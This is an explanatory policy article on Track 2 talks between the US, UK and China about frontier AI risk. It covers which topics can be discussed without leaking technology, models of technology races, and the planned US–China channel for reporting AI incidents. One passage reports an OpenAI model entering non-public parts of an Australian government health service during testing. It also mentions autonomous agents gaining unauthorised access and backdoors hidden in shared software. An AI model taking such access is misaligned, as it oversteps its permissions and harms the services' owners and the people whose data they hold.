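# Unofficial US, UK and Chinese talks on frontier AI risk: which topics can be discussed without leaking sensitive technology

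## The unofficial talks and how they relate to official ones

Since 2019, researchers, former officials and company staff from the United States and China have met outside formal negotiations to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. British participants have joined some of these meetings. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can work out what those governments might later agree on, or at least what each side means by the words it uses. The meetings also risk leaking sensitive technology, because the people best able to explain how an AI system goes wrong often know how to build one, and their explanations can reveal part of how to do it. The size of that risk depends on the topic, who attends and where the conclusions go afterwards.

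Diplomats classify meetings of this kind by their distance from government. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial and involve private citizens such as academics, former officials and company staff. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part. Those officials can take ideas back to their governments, but the other participants will also read their remarks as a hint of the government's position, even if the organisers have said that everyone is speaking in a personal capacity.

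The talks concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back once they are published. Several leading Chinese companies publish their weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those of their strongest models private. The American and Chinese sides therefore do not have equal secrets to protect. American researchers can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it on their own computers, but Chinese researchers must study closed American models without access to the weights.

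### What unofficial talks can do

Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two former US officials who take part in a long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University, made the usual case for Track 2 in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference. Edelman's main argument was that unofficial talks give governments deniability. Participants explore ideas on which the two countries' policies might overlap, and the governments can then adopt some of the results or none. If an official raised the same idea in a negotiation, the other side could treat it as an offer. Edelman also said that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to do that work.

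Hass and Edelman both have an interest in the reputation of Track 2 talks, but Hass raised the main doubt about them. He has heard much scepticism, both in government and since leaving it, that people who hold no office can advance anything. Edelman conceded that a Track 2 meeting can never have better access than a Track 1 meeting, but he hoped it could produce better ideas.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, suggests another reason to think that governments need the help. It argues that the US and Chinese governments both have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the officials who know how to test frontier models are mostly not the ones with the power to make decisions. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience of evaluating frontier models than any other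 federal body, but it cannot license a model or block its release. In China, many ministries and agencies have a stake in the matter, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risk.

Unofficial talks can get around part of this, because participants don't need a mandate to be invited. A convener can invite both an engineer who runs dangerous-capability tests and a retired diplomat who knows how agreements fail. But the engineer could also leak the most, including testing methods the diplomat never learned. Track 2 talks are useful because they bring such people together, which is also why the choice of topic matters. Inviting only generalists would avoid the problem but remove much of the reason for meeting.

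### The main series

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the first official talks in 2024, describes how the dialogue works. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation pay for the meetings. The two teams of security and technology experts meet quietly in neutral countries, and they kept meeting through the pandemic and a change of US president. They held their ninth meeting in Munich in February 2024.

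These talks are mostly about military uses of AI. The two teams have agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality, and should operate under appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither team had to describe a particular weapon or model, because they were comparing principles, which can be discussed without technical detail.

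In Munich the teams discussed six terms for their glossary, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Rather than write shared definitions, they placed side by side the ones that each government's agencies had published, so that a reader could see where the definitions differ. This is modest work, but it carries little risk of leaks because all the material was public before the meeting.

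The best candidate for an idea that reached governments from such meetings is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this principle in Lima in November 2024, some months after Brookings had described the teams' common position on it. The timing is consistent with the influence the organisers hoped for but does not establish it, because the US government had already adopted the principle for its own forces in 2022. The dialogue's contribution may have been narrower, giving the American side some evidence that Chinese experts would accept the same statement.

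Ideas also move from official talks to unofficial ones. Unofficial groups learn from a summit which subjects their governments have admitted an interest in, and then work on those subjects. Two weeks after the Washington summit of September 2026, experts met at Brookings for a discussion, which China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered for Chinese readers.

Four computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Later meetings followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The IDAIS scientists start from the technology, especially the possibility that humans lose control of very capable systems, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams start from armies and escalation. The scientists also work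 more publicly, and their meetings usually end in a signed statement. Writing a public statement helps guard against leaks, because it includes only what all the signatories were willing to publish. That safeguard doesn't cover the discussions leading up to the statement, in which the scientists, many of whom do technical research, have more to disclose than a panel of security experts would.

These two are the best known of several unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries.

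### The official sequence

Official contact on frontier AI risk began at a multilateral meeting, the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain invited China over the objections of some British politicians, and the Chinese delegation signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and about two dozen other countries. Later that month Biden and Xi endorsed a dialogue on AI between their two governments.

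That dialogue consisted of one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, the US sent the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said that the diplomats had not prepared and that the delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the result. The dialogue lapsed when the US administration changed.

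Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on staffing, saying that generalists from diplomacy and the security council ran the channel without support from an institution with technical knowledge and authority. One case is not enough to establish this, since new administrations drop their predecessors' projects for many reasons and have dropped better-staffed ones too. Hass's complaint about the agenda is easier to accept, and it raises doubts about how much Track 2 helped. By the Geneva meeting, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for about five years and had publicly offered to inform the official talks. If the governments still could not settle an agenda, the teams' groundwork either did not reach the people preparing the meeting or did not cover what they needed.

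AI came up again in May 2026, when President Trump met Xi in Beijing. The Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit. The US government issued no matching statement at the time, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready.

The dialogue eventually began within the trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two teams. In calling this the first dialogue, China evidently does not count the earlier Geneva talks. Trade negotiators have access to their leaders, which the Geneva delegations may have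 lacked, but they have no particular knowledge of frontier models. Asia Society had also already warned that Bessent's small staff would be stretched.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold another round of the dialogue by November and to set up a direct line for AI incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon wrote in a post that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

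The two governments use different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use the term, which Trump prefers. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's bulletin on the same agreement, uses "AI" throughout. American officials use the new term for everything that others call AI, whereas researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a future machine that surpasses humans at everything. A researcher who takes the official phrase in its technical sense will misread the agenda. A side-by-side glossary was a sensible precaution against this sort of confusion.

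In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He also expected the sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded more cautious the same day, telling reporters that the two sides had talked at a technical level but there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, since Bessent was describing a plan and Rubio the current state of the talks.

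### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The two governments' accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was broader and vaguer. It mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military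 Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, attributes similarly general wording to Xi himself.

Trump offered a third version, telling reporters in Washington that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. A day earlier, at the APEC session, he had promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. The two remarks are compatible, since a bilateral guardrail is not a global regulation, but they leave a narrow range of policies that would fit both.

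The two governments reached a spoken understanding in Shenzhen, but they describe it differently and published no text of it. This gives the unofficial groups an opening to work on a question that someone has to answer, which is what "involved" means when a commander approves a plan that a machine drew up. Neither government has committed to an answer, so a Track 2 paper could propose one without contradicting either of them.

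The next round of the dialogue had not yet taken place when the leaders left Shenzhen. UDN gave its date as 27 November and described the two teams settling the agenda, participants and topics beforehand, in person and online. If that account is right, the governments had at least learned the lesson Hass drew from Geneva. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

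### The British part

The United Kingdom is not part of the US–China dialogue, but it has had influence by bringing the two sides together. The Bletchley summit brought Chinese and American officials together to discuss frontier risk six months before the Geneva talks, and the first IDAIS meeting took place in Britain a few weeks before Bletchley. A third country can be a useful host because it is not one of the two main rivals, though Chinese participants are unlikely to regard a close American ally as neutral.

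Britain also has technical expertise of its own. The government founded the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models, including unreleased American ones. This experience makes them valuable in any discussion of AI risk, but a British expert who speaks too freely may disclose an American company's secrets to Chinese colleagues, at a meeting where the US government would have had no say in the attendees or agenda.

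## How to judge whether a topic is safe to discuss

A British evaluator who talks to Chinese colleagues about testing an American model could explain a method that helps them build a stronger model of their own, or let slip how strong the American one already is. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) bases its advice to organisers on this distinction. Guest and Williams, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote mainly about meetings between Americans and Chinese, but expected much of their advice to apply to other countries and to Track 1.5 talks.

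### Two ways a meeting can leak

Capability proliferation is the spread of knowledge or assets that help others build AI systems with offensive or dual-use abilities. Dual-use abilities have both civilian and military uses, or more broadly both good and harmful ones. For example, a model that can write sophisticated code for a bank can also write it for a hacker.

Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing, against a government's wishes, how strong a country's or developer's AI systems are. This includes an engineer describing an unreleased model to build trust without her government's agreement, but not a government choosing to publish the information.

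A good explanation of a safety technique can be enough to spread sensitive technology. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. This makes the model easier to steer, which removes some dangers but also makes it more useful for whatever its owner wants, including military work. Researchers call this side effect a capabilities externality. Guest and Williams also mention interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model and seems to have contributed to methods for handling longer texts. Even describing how a company audits its model for misuse could expose facts about the model's design or training data that would help someone copy it.

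A rival who learns such things might use them to build weapons or compete better economically. Guest and Williams add that proliferation could make accidents more likely, because closely matched developers may cut corners on safety and because each additional developer of powerful systems might be careless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reached a related result with a mathematical model of states competing over a risky technology. In their model, when the rivalry is moderate, the state that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leak that closed the gap could therefore lead that state to use the technology when it otherwise would not.

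Disclosure can be deliberate, like the engineer's, or incidental. Participants may want to discuss which research areas their countries or companies are investing in, for instance, and find that they can't do so without hinting at what those investments have produced. Guest and Williams give three reasons why a government might mind:

- A rival who knows that a country is strong in AI-assisted cyber defence can invest in better attacks, or compete in some other field.
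- A rival who learns that the AI systems running a power grid or a port are fragile knows what to target.
- Uncertainty about a country's military AI may deter a rival, who might act more boldly once it is gone.

Guest and Williams apply the same test to most of the themes in their brief. A topic carries little proliferation risk if people can discuss it without non-public technical details of AI systems, and little disclosure risk if they can discuss it without non-public facts about capabilities. An organiser can therefore ask whether a useful discussion of any proposed topic would need either kind of information.

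The word "useful" matters because any topic is safe if participants only repeat public statements. For example, participants discussing when a company should delay a model's release can usefully compare who decides, what evidence that person must see and whether anyone outside the company can object, all without revealing secrets. The topic fails if the discussion is useful only once someone reveals the test score that made their own company delay. Guest and Williams concede several times that talks would be more productive if people could cite their unreleased systems, and they leave open how much leakage a given gain in safety would justify.

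The test also treats published information as safe. It mostly is, but drawing attention to an idea or a piece of data can add to the risk even when it is already known. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls this an attention hazard (the definition appears in *types of information hazards*, a forum post that collects them). It is one type of information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Thousands of papers on AI training methods are public, and most of the methods in them turn out not to matter much. An engineer from a leading company who points to one worth reading discloses no secret, but may save her listeners months of work. So a topic can pass the test and still leak sensitive information if the people in the room know which published results work.

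In other cases the test is too strict. An incident desk's phone number is non-public, but a rival can't build anything with it. Non-public information is sensitive only if it concerns how a system works, how capable it is or how its owner protects it. Guest and Williams add the last of these because a participant who knows in detail how a company secures its model weights could use that knowledge to get around the defences.

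### Risks that arise when rivals work together

This test suits conversations, but joint research by scientists from rival countries carries other risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four of them. Some of its 22 authors have some stake in the answer, since Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind IDAIS, and Yoshua Bengio is a founding convener of IDAIS.

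Joint work might make the world's best AI systems more capable. A government that wanted those gains for itself would dislike this, and some projects may be too dangerous for anyone to pursue. Joint work might also help a country's rival more than the country itself. This worries whichever country is ahead, because it has more to teach and its partner may also benefit from the project's computers or expertise.

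A joint project could also expose sensitive information unrelated to AI. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of researchers estimating how much damage AI-assisted hacking could do to a country's digital infrastructure. To do this well, they would need detailed knowledge of the infrastructure, including its weaknesses, and their foreign colleagues would learn it too. Finally, a hostile partner could abuse the cooperation, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or using computers lent for safety research to train other models.

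The two schemes overlap less than one might expect.

| What could go wrong | Guest and Williams | Bucknall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The rival learns how to build stronger AI | Capability proliferation | Helping the rival more than oneself |
| Joint work makes the best AI stronger everywhere | Covered only as spread of know-how | Advancing the global frontier |
| The rival learns how strong one's AI already is | Unintended capabilities disclosure | No separate category |
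| The rival learns secrets that are not about AI | Mostly left out | Exposing other sensitive information |
| A partner tampers with or misuses something shared | Left out | Giving a hostile partner an opening |

The biggest gap in the newer scheme is in the third row. Bucknall and colleagues restrict their category of sensitive information to technology other than AI, so a remark that reveals how good a company's unreleased model is at hacking does not clearly fall under any of their four risks. Such a remark may be the most likely leak at a meeting where people mostly talk. Guest and Williams have no category for sabotage, which makes sense for a two-day discussion where nobody shares software, but less sense once the discussion produces a joint project. They also leave out espionage against attendees, which depends more on the meeting's rules than on its topic.

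Unlike Guest and Williams, Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish a rival's absolute gain from its gain relative to one's own side. If both sides learn the same thing and both needed it, the gap between them doesn't change, so a government that cares only about its lead loses nothing. A government worried about accidents or terrorism might still object, because the technology itself has become more dangerous.

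Bucknall and colleagues used their four risks to rate four areas of technical work: research on verification, shared protocols, shared infrastructure such as computing clusters, and methods for evaluating models. They rated no risk above moderate in any area. Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, got the lowest ratings, "minimal" on all four risks, because writing a protocol mostly codifies what everybody already knows. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues say that their list of risks is not comprehensive. Still, their reason for favouring protocols is close to the test that Guest and Williams use, because nobody has to reveal anything to discuss what everybody already knows.

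### What a topic reveals by being raised

Participants can reveal information through the topics they raise, even if they follow every rule about secrets. Guest and Williams give several examples. If American participants insist that governments prioritize the risk of AI-designed bioweapons, their Chinese counterparts may conclude that an American model has become good at biology. If someone mentions that a company has begun "red teaming" for a particular danger, meaning that it pays people to try to make the model do the dangerous thing, listeners may assume that the model can plausibly do it. A developer that suddenly tightens its precautions may also appear to have built something new. Many precautions, such as dividing up sensitive information among staff, are invisible from outside, so a rival could first learn of them from a remark at a meeting.

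A hypothetical example shows how much raising a topic can reveal. Suppose Chinese experts think there is a 20% chance that an American laboratory has a model that can find serious flaws in industrial control software. They think the Americans at the meeting are 60% likely to raise the subject if the laboratory has such a model, because it will be on their minds, and 20% likely if it doesn't, because people sometimes worry about industrial software anyway. If the Americans then raise it, the Chinese experts should increase their estimate that the model exists from 20% to about 43%.

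Now imagine 100 meetings of this kind. In 20 of them the laboratory has the model, and the Americans raise the subject in 12 of those. In the other 80 it does not, and they raise it in 16. The subject therefore comes up 28 times, and in 12 of the 28 the model exists:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

The Chinese experts now put the chance that the laboratory has the model at 43%, more than double their earlier estimate, although nobody mentioned a model. If the subject had not come up, their estimate would have fallen to about 11%, because the laboratory has the model in only 8 of the 72 meetings where that happens. A second hint can raise the estimate further. If an American later lingers on the subject, and this is an independent clue that is also three times as likely when the model exists, the estimate rises from 43% to about 69%.

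The ratio between the 60% and the 20% matters more than the invented numbers themselves. If the ratio is one, the listener learns nothing. Organisers can achieve this with a fixed agenda. Suppose they put industrial software on the agenda of every meeting, whatever anyone has built. The subject then comes up in all 100 meetings, the model exists in 20 of them, and the listener's belief that it exists stays at 20%.

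A fixed agenda can still hint at what participants know if that knowledge influenced the choice of topics, as it would if the American side drafted the agenda a week earlier. To avoid this, a host from a third country could write it, or the organisers could take the topics from a document that both governments have already published. Even then, participants can reveal something by how long they spend on an item or how well prepared they seem.

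In the example, the model probably still does not exist even after the Americans raise the subject. Guest and Williams say repeatedly that the listeners' inference may be wrong. A wrong inference can also do damage, because a government that believes its rival has pulled ahead may start a crash programme to match a model that does not exist.

### Whether it is safer to know a rival's strength

So far we have considered disclosure only as a loss for the country whose secret gets out. It is less clear whether disclosure is bad for everyone who might suffer from an AI accident, and two mathematical models of technology races produce different results.

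*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

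The paper solves the game for three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. The formulas give these chances of disaster in a race between two teams.

| Setting | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
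| Lower enmity, cutting corners matters more (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. In the first row, making capabilities public is worse than keeping them private, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. When capabilities are private, a team takes risks only if it knows it is weak, and it wins only if the other team is weak too, which is less common than two teams being close. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information generally adds to the danger, but they noted an exception in the second row, where enmity is low, capability matters less, and public information is safer than private.

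A later model changed the way the race is won. In Armstrong and colleagues' version the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, each with a performance level k that again equals capability minus safety, and the first state's chance of winning is

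e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and more than 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit the formula turns into the older rule, so the older model is a special case of the newer one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing capabilities has two opposite effects. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead has little to fear, but states that discover they are level have a reason to skimp on safety. Which effect is stronger depends on m, a measure of how much a lead in capability, rather than luck, decides the race. If luck matters a good deal, even level rivals gain too little from cutting corners to risk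 a disaster, so public information is safer than private. Public information becomes more dangerous only when small leads are decisive. In the main case simulated, with strong enmity between the states, this happens at an m of about 6. That value is not extreme, since it gives a state with a lead of 0.1, in a race where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, about a 65% chance of winning.

They also confirmed that the risk is never higher when developers know no one's capability, including their own, than when each knows only its own. That result has little practical use for a meeting, because developers can't forget what their own models do.

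Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is (m), though anyone deciding what to discuss in 2026 would want to know. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is low when a technology is new and the route to it uncertain, and rises as the route becomes clear. Their main example is the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments believed they could forecast when a bomb would be ready, and they put speed and secrecy first. The same disclosure might therefore be calming early in a race and dangerous later. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who then thought transformative AI was still decades away. Readers in 2026 have less reason to assume that the race is at an early stage.

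The article's other historical cases illustrate the theory better than they test it, because they were chosen to represent each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. Sputnik is the case of a public demonstration between close rivals. The Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa, the opposite case, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990. No rival raced to match a programme whose progress it could not see.

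Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of private information with a large gap between rivals. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force, thinking it was far behind, built quickly. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest disclosure might have prevented the build-up. Yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Accurate information did not stop the programme once it was under way, which suggests that it has to come early or that the race had other causes.

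Both models also compare a world where everybody knows everything about capabilities with one where nobody does. A leak at an unofficial meeting gives one side only a fragment of information about the other, which it can't check and may misread. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a plain-language summary of their work, warned readers against trusting any single model, including their own. Guest and Williams considered both models and decided that the effect on racing was too uncertain to rely on. They noted that the models treat developers as coherent actors who maximise expected payoffs, and that a leak might correct an exaggerated view of a rival or create one. For example, participants may hint at secret projects to impress their hosts, and nobody at the table can verify the hint. Guest and Williams suggested debriefing participants afterwards to check whether they had formed a distorted picture.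 They based their case for caution on the national-security harms, which do not depend on any theory of races. That seems right, so an organiser should not excuse an accidental leak on the ground that openness calms rivals. The theory supports that claim only in some conditions, and she can't use it to determine whether they hold.

### Disclosures that calmed rivals

Governments have sometimes benefited from deliberately sharing sensitive information with rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a catastrophe for Americans too, so sharing the design also helped protect the United States. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this was possible because early versions of the device were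 simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapon.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It limited what could be observed on each flight by allowing only certified sensors of an agreed resolution and letting the observed country inspect the aircraft before take-off. Late in the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped arms control talks progress.

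In all three cases the governments chose what to reveal and in how much detail, so none of the disclosure was unintended. Participants in a Track 2 meeting have no such authority, even if they are sure that a disclosure would do good. They can still discuss where the limit on disclosure should lie without sharing the sensitive information itself.

*The IAEA Solution*, a paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds an argument for deliberate sharing. In its model of a technology race, the leader offers to share other technical discoveries with the laggard if the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. This agreement can sometimes hold without anyone enforcing it. But only governments, or companies with their permission, could make the offer.

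RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a more cautious lesson from the nuclear devices. It argues that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer in its own interest, but that help with Chinese AI safety must not also advance Chinese AI. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. It also credits the earlier cooperation partly to a track record of contact between experts, which is hard to build if they can't discuss their own fields. A rule against all technical subjects would be easy to enforce, but it would exclude some harmless ones, including devices as simple as the early permissive action links.

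### Questions to ask of an agenda item

An organiser can ask six questions about any agenda item to judge whether discussing it would leak sensitive technology. The questions don't cover whether the topic is worth the time or whether governments would tolerate it. An item that gets a "yes" can stay on the agenda if a narrower or more general version of it gets a "no".

1. Would a useful discussion need non-public technical details of an AI system, or of the defences around it?
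2. Would it need non-public facts about how strong a country's or a company's AI is?
3. Would raising the topic, or dwelling on it, let listeners guess at such facts?
4. Would the knowledge exchanged make AI more capable, and would the rival gain more from it than one's own side?
5. Would participants have to discuss sensitive matters outside AI, such as weak points in a power grid?
6. Would anyone have to share software, hardware or access that a hostile partner could misuse?

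## Emergency preparedness and incident notification

Two governments can agree on whom to call if an AI system gets out of control without telling each other how their systems work. For hypothetical emergencies, the answer to most of the six questions is therefore "no". Real emergencies are harder to discuss because the first notification reveals that something went wrong and may reveal which model caused it.

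### The Venice proposal

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the scientists' meeting in Venice that September, calls on states to prepare for AI emergencies. The text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* asks states to agree on technical and institutional measures to prepare for advanced AI systems "regardless of their development timescale". That phrase helps to prevent leaks because participants don't first have to settle how soon dangerous systems will arrive. To settle that, they would compare forecasts, and a forecast from someone at a leading company hints at what the company has already built.

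The scientists proposed an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and make sure every state adopted a few basic measures: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires. Tripwires are warning signs, such as a test result, that oblige a developer to take precautions. The scientists also wanted experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

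A contingency plan consists mostly of names, deadlines and procedures. A register is much more sensitive because foreign officials could learn from it which models exist before their developers announce them. Scientists can use published tests to debate where to put a tripwire, but a government that reports a model crossing it has disclosed how strong the model is. An unofficial group could safely draft the whole scheme if it left the register and the test results blank.

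### The channel agreed in September 2026

The two governments have taken up only a small part of this agenda. Before Xi's visit to Washington, they discussed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Bessent said at the time that the United States wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

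After the summit, each government described the channel in a single sentence, and ChinaTechNews printed both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese version differs only in using "AI" instead of "SI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests that they see the AI channel as separate.

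EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by 17 November the two governments had not announced who would staff the channel, what would qualify as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent had said only that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. On that reading, each country reports only on itself. But a government whose hospital computers have just failed will also want to ask whether the other country's models were involved, even if it has nothing to report yet.

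Press reports on the Shenzhen summit mention no decision on triggers or operators, so both were left for the next round of the dialogue. The Chinese account of the summit promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

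Before the summit, three analysts suggested to VOA where the threshold for notification might lie. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or cause great economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

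In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics while the company was training and testing it. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have called for a notice, but Chan's probably would not. A threshold based on access gives earlier warning than one based on harm, but it requires governments to send more notices and so admit more small, embarrassing failures. If they wait for harm, the warning may come too late to prevent damage such as a hospital closure.

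Sisson's distinction is useful for deciding who should handle an incident, but it would be a poor test of whether to send a notice. In the first hours, nobody may know whether an intrusion was deliberate, though officials can at least observe whether a system has stopped working. The US and Chinese governments ran into a similar problem in 2015, when they promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" giving their companies an advantage. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, called that pledge short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

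### What the channel needs

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, who work at the same institute as Williams, had proposed a similar channel some months earlier in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gets a little worse each month. They would also leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

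*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow AI development. The phrase comes from Chinese state television, which had asked for such threats to be kept apart from mere technological competition. Using the same definition for incident notification would be a mistake, because governments would have a reason to send fewer notices if every notice could become an argument for slowing down.

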